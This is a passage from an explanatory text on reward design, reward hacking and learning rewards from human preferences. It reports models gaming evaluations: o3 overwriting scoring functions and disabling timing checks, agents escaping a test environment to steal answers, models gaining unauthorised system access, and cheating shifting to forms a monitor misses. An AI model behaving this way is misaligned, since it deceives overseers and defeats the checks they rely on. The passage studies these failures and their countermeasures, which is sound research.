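Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining several objectives, that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore cannot express rules that maximise the worst objective, give one objective absolute priority or impose a minimum on one while maximising another.

Several reward functions together can express more than a single one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several components that captures it. In the two-corridor example, suppose the robot makes one trip through both corridors, without discounting. Let the first reward be 1 for keeping left in the first corridor and −1 for keeping left in the second, and let the second reward be the negative of the first. Both totals are 0 if the robot uses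 the same side twice, but one of them is −1 if it switches. A robot that maximises the lower total therefore does what the designer wants, without any memory. Bowling and colleagues respond that this extra power always comes from breaking at least one of the axioms, so anyone who finds all five compelling does not need it.

A single reward can sometimes represent several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an animal's pain and hunger cannot share one signal because pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait. But *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the reward can weight pain and hunger according to the animal's condition if that condition is part of the state. The paper finds it harder to combine drives that act as minimum requirements. An animal has to keep both its temperature and its water above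 lethal limits, and extra water does not make up for being too cold.

None of these results refutes "Reward is enough", whose argument requires only that some rewards produce intelligence, not that every goal has a reward. They matter more for deciding what people should ask agents to do. Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, using one would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective from a separate reward can adapt almost immediately when the objectives' relative importance changes.

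### Rare rewards and bonuses

A reward that expresses the goal perfectly may still be too rare to learn from, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience their agents would need. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Abel and colleagues compare these smaller rewards to bread crumbs.

Added rewards can change the task. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces might capture many and lose the game. One precaution is to keep the added rewards small. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language-model agents that search for information and then answer a question. The answer earns a score from 0 to 1, and progress in finding the right documents earns up to 0.25 more. A completely correct answer therefore always scores higher than a completely wrong one, and the bonus can still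 distinguish between attempts with equally good answers. But the bonus can also rank a partly correct answer above a better one. An answer scoring 0.5 with the full bonus gets 0.75, more than an answer scoring 0.7 with no bonus.

In an environment with loops, even a modest bonus can add up. Suppose the designer of the two rooms wants to encourage "go" and pays a bonus b each time the agent enters room B. With γ = 0.9, going to B and finishing returns b + 4.5. Walking back and forth forever earns the bonus on every second step:

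b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / 0.19 ≈ 5.26b

Looping is better than finishing when 5.26b is greater than b + 4.5, which happens when b is above about 1.06. With a bonus of 2, looping returns about 10.5 and finishing returns 6.5, so an agent that learned perfectly would never collect the 5. A smaller bonus can cause this when the agent gives more weight to the future. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of about 0.1 is enough.

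### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

States that end the episode have a potential of 0. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential, but loses that reward when it leaves.

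Suppose room A has a potential of 0 and room B has a potential of 2. "Go" now earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and "back" earns 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. One trip around the loop is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0, so walking in circles gains nothing. "Finish" earns 5 − 2 = 3, which makes the value of "go" 1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.5, as before. "Take" is still worth 1. The agent gets 1.8 for entering B, well above the 1.06 that made a plain bonus harmful, but it cannot get that reward again without first receiving −2 for going back.

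The same cancellation happens in any environment. Over an episode that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. From room A, the change is 0 because room A's potential is 0.

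Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based bonuses are the only generally safe ones. For any other bonus based on the state, action and next state, there is some environment and reward in which it changes the best policy. A plain bonus of 0.5 for entering B doesn't change the best policy in the two rooms with γ = 0.9, but its designer has to know the environment to be sure.

Shaping can speed up learning considerably. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimate for "go" stayed at 0 throughout the first episode. With the potential of 2, the first "go" raises it to 0.9. The ideal potential for each state is its highest achievable value, 4.5 for A and 5 for B. "Go" and "finish" then both earn 0, while "take" earns −3.5 and "back" earns −0.95, so the agent can pick the best action by looking only at the next reward. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent,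 but a rough guess can still help. Ng and colleagues suggest basing potentials on the distance to the goal or on the subgoals reached so far.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Shaping shows that quite different rewards can lead to the same best policy. The table gives several rewards for the two rooms, with γ = 0.9.

| Change to the reward | take | go | finish | back | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
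| None | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | go, finish |
| Everything doubled | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | go, finish |
| Potential of 2 in B | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | −2 | go, finish |
| "Finish" pays 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | go, finish |
| 1 added to every action | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | loop forever |
| Everything 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

Adding 1 to the reward for every action gives the agent an incentive to stay in the building, because walking back and forth now returns 10, compared with 6.4 for finishing.

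Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that an individual reward, such as 7, has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses.

Behaviour therefore does not identify a reward. Someone who watches an agent go to B and finish cannot tell which of four rewards in the table it is maximising, or whether all its rewards are 0 and it chose this route by chance. This is a basic difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour.

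*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues that whether such ambiguity is a problem depends on how the inferred reward will be used. If the agent will act in the same two rooms, any reward that makes "go, finish" the only best policy is good enough. But suppose the 5 is moved ten steps away. Under the original reward, the walk is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 5, or about 1.74, which is still better than taking the 1. Under a reward that gives only 2 for "finish", the walk is worth about 0.70, and the agent should take the 1. The two rewards produced identical behaviour in the original building, so watching the agent there could not have revealed the difference.

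## Why a written reward departs from a poorly defined task

A suitable reward may exist for a task even though nobody knows how to write it down. Most people can tell whether a table is clean or an answer is helpful, but few could state a rule that settles every case. A rule for clean tables would have to cover water stains, scratches, crumbs under plates and papers somebody left there on purpose.

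A designer therefore writes a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended task and may come apart from it. For the table, the proxy might be the number of crumbs that a camera can no longer see. For the answer, it might be the number of sources cited. An agent that scores highly on the reward without doing the intended task is reward hacking. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

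1. The designer writes a proxy that agrees with the intention on the behaviours the designer has considered.
2. Optimisation searches beyond those behaviours.
3. Some of what it finds scores higher on the proxy and serves the intention worse.

Suppose "take" in room A now means emptying a small bin, which is worth 1 to the designer, and "finish" in room B means wiping a dirty table, which is worth 5. The designer cannot measure cleanliness directly and pays the agent according to a camera. Room B also contains a tablecloth. Throwing it over the dirt hides every crumb and smear, so the camera pays 6, although a covered mess is worth 0 to the designer. With γ = 0.9, the returns from room A are:

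| Plan | Return by the designer's intention | Return by the camera |
|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 1 |
| go, finish | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| go, cover | 0 | 5.4 |

A designer who checks only the first two plans finds a perfect match. An agent that explores enough will settle on the third, and a better learning algorithm will only make it do so sooner. But each of these assumptions could be wrong: the designer might think of the tablecloth, the agent might never try it, or the camera might happen to give a covered table a low score.

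### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

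The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, so the boat's circling is a real example of the loop that a carelessly chosen bonus created between the two rooms.

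DQN's tunnelling strategy in Breakout came from the same kind of search. Nobody programmed it either, and researchers admired it because they wanted a high score. People use reinforcement learning largely to find strategies that the designer did not think of, so a designer cannot simply remove the second premise.

### Failures with other causes

Bad behaviour alone does not show that an agent is reward hacking, because the agent may have failed to learn. That is why DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. The boat, in contrast, scored very well on the reward it was given.

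An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviors earn the same reward as long as the coin stays there, but if someone moves it, the agent may run past it and miss the reward. Rewriting the reward would not help, since it is already correct, but training on levels with the coin in different places might.

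Reward tampering is a special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by putting a sticker over the camera used to compute it. The standard framework assumes the agent cannot do this, but a program that can edit files on the computer that scores it may be able to.

### A definition of a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

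J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

The rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Otherwise they are unhackable, even if two policies tie under one reward and differ under the other. In the table above, "go, cover" and "go, finish" are such a pair, so the camera's reward is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

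| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes |

In the first row, the designer leaves out the kitchen, and this does no harm. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the attic alone scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, although cleaning those two rooms is truly better. The last two rows replace unequal values with equal ones, which is safe unless the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom combined. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as the omitted ones together matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes. Checking this requires the true values, which the designer of a vague task doesn't know.

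### Almost every proxy is hackable

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but most of the learning methods described earlier use policies that choose at random to some degree. For these policies, the condition for an unhackable pair is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in exactly the same order.

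The two-room example shows why. Suppose there is no tablecloth and the designer forgets the bin, so the proxy gives 0 for "take" but is otherwise correct. There are three plans without randomness. "Take" has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. "Go, finish" returns 4.5 under both the true reward and the proxy, and walking back and forth forever returns 0 under both. The proxy never reverses the true order of two plans, so it is unhackable over these three.

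If the agent can choose between plans by a weighted coin toss, the pair of rewards is hackable. "Take" is 22% of the way from the worst plan to the best by the true reward (1/4.5 ≈ 0.22), and 0% of the way by the proxy. An agent that follows "go, finish" with probability 11% and otherwise walks in circles is 11% of the way by both measures, with a return of 0.5. Switching from "take" to this mixed plan therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

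The same construction works whenever a policy has different positions on the two scales, because some mixture always falls between them. It fails only if every policy has the same position on both scales, in which case the rankings are identical. This simple version of the proof lets the agent toss its coin once and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof for policies that depend only on the current state, but such policies can produce the reversal in this example too. An agent that always chooses "go" and finishes on only 2% of its visits to B has a return of about 0.44 under both rewards.

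Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the theorem applies to any set of policies in which all the action probabilities can vary a little in every direction. Such a set can contain only policies that come close to the highest proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies.

Skalse and colleagues stated, however, that a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, always allows a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are how often it is expected to take each action in each state. With only two policies of different true value, for example, a proxy that separates them must either rank them correctly or reverse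 them.

### What the theorem leaves open

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts every misordered pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find either one. It is also symmetric, so it counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy. For example, a dish-washing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this is no practical concern because a robot learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a way to do that.

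Under a less strict definition, a proxy is hackable if optimising it leaves the designer worse off than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a version by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy whose behaviour the designer already knows. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. It is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy.

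Suppose the reference agent chooses "take" in half of its episodes and "go, finish" in the other half, for an average true return of 2.75. The camera's reward matches the true reward in all of those episodes. Covering the table maximizes the camera's reward but has a true return of 0, so this proxy is hackable. The proxy that omits the bin is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues but not by this one, because its best policy, "go, finish", is also best under the true reward. This definition seems closer to what a designer wants to know, although it covers only the optimal policy, and an agent may stop at a different policy before reaching it.

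Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is a hackable proxy if the true reward includes everything else people care about. This conclusion holds up better than their others under their strict definition of hackability. They suggest limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or looking for methods that do not maximise a reward. They also caution against strong conclusions, since the theorem does not establish how likely an agent is to reach a harmful policy.

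### More capable agents and sudden failures

How often a faulty proxy does harm is a question for experiments. Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments in which they also knew the true reward. They trained agents on each proxy, varied the agents' capacity and then measured their true return. The proxies had three kinds of fault:

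- Misweighting means that the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too little weight on smooth acceleration compared with commute time.
- A wrong ontology means that the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- A wrong scope means that the proxy measures the right quantity in only part of the area that matters, such as some of the roads.

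A wrong ontology can look harmless. Suppose 90 cars are on a main road and 10 are waiting to join it. If the 10 join, everyone drives at 40 miles per hour. If a traffic controller holds them back, the 90 drive at 50 and the 10 stand still, which raises the average speed to 45 even though those 10 drivers never arrive.

The true return fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden, qualitative change in behaviour as the agents' capacity increased. The tablecloth example shows how this can happen. An agent whose gripper is too weak to lift the cloth wipes the table, and its return is 4.5 by both measures. An agent with a stronger gripper covers the table instead, which raises the camera's return to 5.4 but lowers the true return to 0. Tests on the weaker agent would not have revealed this problem, and the proxy return, the only number the designer can see,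 improved throughout.

The other four faulty proxies did not lower the true return, which supports the reply that many proxies work well. OpenAI also wrote, when discussing the boat example, that imperfect measures often work. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be faulty, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

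The reply is most convincing where the task has an exact definition. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a reward for winning is not a proxy if winning is the whole aim. The reply is weaker for tables and helpful answers, because designers have no true reward to check against. A proxy that has worked so far may have worked only because the agents were too weak to exploit its flaws.

### Language models that know better

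The boat's agent did not know what a race was. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is strong evidence that even a model that understands people's intentions can't be relied on to follow them where the reward has a gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested several on programming and AI research tasks and reported mainly on OpenAI's o3.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated. It also disabled the step that made timing accurate, so it appeared to run in almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

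On HCAST, METR's general set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. The figures may be too low, since METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught.

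METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it was not always aware of the problem. Changing the instructions had little effect on the task METR used to test this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces part of the results. The model cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 19 of 20 when it was also told to use only methods the designer probably intended. That difference is too small to show that the added request made cheating more likely. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

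METR points out that its scores were not rewards, because no training took place during the tests. It infers that the models learned to cheat in training environments that resembled the tests, then did the same in the tests. Understanding the intention of a task does not prevent a model from learning to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. When a model can earn reward by cheating, it receives the same reward whether or not it knows it is cheating.

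In 2025 METR still considered the cheating it had seen fairly benign, because the models described it openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses separate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It attributes them partly to poor security and partly to alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

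### Seeking reward, and what else it teaches

A model could cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any thought of reward. It could also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does not always cheat, since it behaves well when it believes that good behaviour is rewarded. In one test, a model asked for a random odd number returned 4 when a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

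To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

grader gap = rate of the style in the first copy − rate of the style in the second copy

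If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Using two copies matters because a single model might adopt a style just from reading about it so often.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In one task, the model could succeed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. By the late stage of the run, whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

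These versions had no safety training, so the results do not give the rate for the models people use. But they weaken the argument that a stronger model will use its knowledge of what people want to fill the gaps in a reward, because it can use the same knowledge to predict what the grader will reward. Good test results also become harder to interpret, because a reward-seeking model will be honest in a test if it believes the test rewards honesty.

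Learning to cheat on some tasks may also change how a model behaves on others. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, cite that study as evidence that reward hacking could generalise to deception and the sabotage of research, and a later Anthropic study, from August 2026, as evidence that it could generalise to autonomous cyberattacks. If this holds widely, a gap in the reward for a programming exercise can do much more harm than producing a few wrong programs.

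One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers give the model instructions that allow or request the cheating during training and remove them after training. They hope that cheating on request does not teach the model to cheat unasked.

### Patching the reward

Designers can also repair the reward each time they find a hack. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts usually arrive at detailed reward functions by ad hoc trial and error. A rule that a covered table earns nothing would fix the camera's reward in the two rooms. But a patch covers only behaviour that somebody has noticed, and the agent keeps searching for other ways to earn reward.

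A common fix is to have a monitor, often another AI model, subtract reward when it detects cheating. METR warned in 2025 that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. Ward and colleagues tested the problem with an 8-billion-parameter language model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned both a solution and the test used to check it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

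Their monitor detected every test that always passes and nothing else. Without a monitor, the model returned such tests in most of its attempts. With a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped returning them and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. The monitor missed these deletions, so a developer who relied on it would have seen a cheating rate of zero.

Their alternative, called GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from each attempt:

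1. Add two new sets of parameters to the model, one to keep and one to discard, and leave the original parameters fixed.
2. When the monitor flags an attempt, update only the set to discard.
3. When it does not, update both sets.
4. Also train the model with only the set to keep, in a separate environment where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, delete the set to discard.

Before the deletion, in up to 38% of attempts, the model returned tests that always pass. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and on a version of the puzzle that allows no cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Using the monitor this way was necessary, since the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion when both sets learned from every attempt.

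The advantage explains part of this. When the full model already earns full reward with one kind of cheating, a different kind earns no more, so training does not strengthen it. When detected cheating is penalized, the undetected kind becomes better than average. Ward and colleagues admit that this cannot explain all their results, because in some smaller experiments undetected cheating continued throughout training and the deletion still reduced it.

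GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the parameters that were deleted. If every attempt is a cheat, the model has no honest attempts to learn from. The method also fails if what the deleted parameters learn from detected cheating does not extend to undetected cheating. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, single-response tasks and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues also chose environments in which penalties were known to backfire, and did not measure how often that happens in practice. Hu, Ward and colleagues also stress the small models and simple monitors in their shorter account, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026).

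METR preferred to patch the scoring, using the monitor to find holes and closing them without penalising the model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Cheating rates in late 2026 varied widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These differences suggest that developers can greatly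 reduce reward hacking, at least in the forms that tests detect.

A low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, however. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Fable 5.2 in an environment where it was known to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

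## Learning the reward from human comparisons

Someone who cannot define a clean table can usually say which of two tables is cleaner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses this ability to train an agent. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent tries to maximise the model's predicted reward. Methods that use comparisons instead of a hand-written reward are called preference-based training.

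A person could instead demonstrate the task, and the agent could copy the demonstrations or infer a reward from them by inverse reinforcement learning. But some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, are hard to demonstrate even for people who would recognise success. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, add that a demonstrator has to know how to do the task, and that an agent that only imitates cannot do much better than its teacher.

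A person could not score everything the agent does, because deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people judge less than 1% of that experience, and the model supplies the rewards for the rest.

### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward.
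2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who prefers one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the paid raters usually answered within three to five seconds. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Single frames would have required many more comparisons. Very short clips wasted time, because raters needed a moment to understand each scene regardless of the clip's length.

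Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because their comparisons were more consistent. To choose the pairs, they trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method helped less than they had hoped, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From comparisons to rewards

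The reward model predicts a reward for each step, but a person judges whole clips. To connect the two, the method adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, which gives totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It has the same form as the softmax policy, so only the difference between the totals matters. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

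If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The reward model's loss for one comparison is

L = −[ μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P) ]

where μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the person chose the second and ½ for a tie. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if the person chooses the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to R₁ is P − μ, which is −0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. An expected answer therefore raises R₁ a little, and a surprising one lowers it much more.

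According to the formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between the clips grows. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are coin tosses, which changes the prediction to

0.9P + 0.05

In the example, this adjustment lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. It matters more when the two totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, a wrong answer produces a loss of 10 under the original formula but only about 3 under the adjusted one, so it distorts the reward less. Raters who chose at random on 10% of pairs would make mistakes on 5% of all pairs. Ibarz and colleagues found that their own raters made mistakes on 5% to 10%.

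Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal whether the rewards include such a constant. Yet in the two rooms, adding 1 to every reward made it best to walk in circles forever. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of 0. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because an ending such as a robot's fall could reveal the task. Without endings, a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best.

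### A reward that keeps changing

The predicted rewards change whenever the reward model learns from new answers, so an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one. Christiano and colleagues wanted algorithms that could cope with these changes, so they chose policy gradient methods, using A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots. They had to adjust TRPO's bonus for randomness because the method's small steps can leave the agent exploring too little when the reward changes.

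Ibarz and colleagues used a version of DQN instead of policy gradients. Its replay memory would normally fill up with outdated rewards, so they stored transitions without rewards and recalculated the rewards each time the agent learned from them. With simulated raters, this agent scored higher than the earlier method on Breakout (about 100 against 20) and Enduro (1,600 against 0), but lower on Beam Rider (3,000 against 10,000).

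### Robots, games and a backflip

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. On Atari they also blacked out the score on the screen. They then compared the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater that always chose the clip with more true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, a useful form of reward shaping.

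The Atari tests used the seven games from the first DQN study and 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agents learned something on most of the games but often did worse than agents trained the ordinary way. On Enduro, a driving game in which an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, human feedback worked better than ordinary training with the same algorithm, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Q\*bert the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

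The same method also taught behaviours that had no predefined reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. An agent playing the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars, instead of passing them, from about 1,300. Some of the researchers gave the feedback for these tasks themselves, and they judged the results by watching because they had no score. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

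### When the feedback stops

Results were much worse when a simulated rater gave all its comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good. The agent then maximised this incomplete reward by keeping the ball in play, endlessly repeating the same sequence of shots.

A learned reward is therefore still a proxy, even if the comparisons behind it are accurate. Ibarz and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes that earned more and more predicted reward while their true scores collapsed.

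The loopholes did not last when new comparisons kept arriving during training. In the two rooms, suppose people have compared many tables, but the agent has not yet thrown the cloth over one. The reward model has learned to give higher rewards to surfaces without visible crumbs, so it predicts 6 for covering the table and 5 for wiping it, which implies a probability of 0.73 that a person will prefer covering. If the agent starts to cover tables, the rater sees clips of this and chooses wiping, and the next update lowers the predicted reward for covering. Routine comparisons can therefore find and correct the hack, whereas patching a written reward depends on somebody noticing it.

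Continued feedback can also mislead the agent. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, raters of Breakout and Pong cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agents sometimes learned to drop the ball because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Expert demonstrations helped in that game, where comparisons alone led to no progress.

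### How true quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far an agent can maximise a learned reward before true quality falls. The agents were language models that wrote answers to prompts. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on 90,000 of them. The gold model's score then served as the measure of true quality for the policy's answers.

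They maximised the smaller models' predictions in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The true quality R, measured from a starting value of 0, closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
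- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

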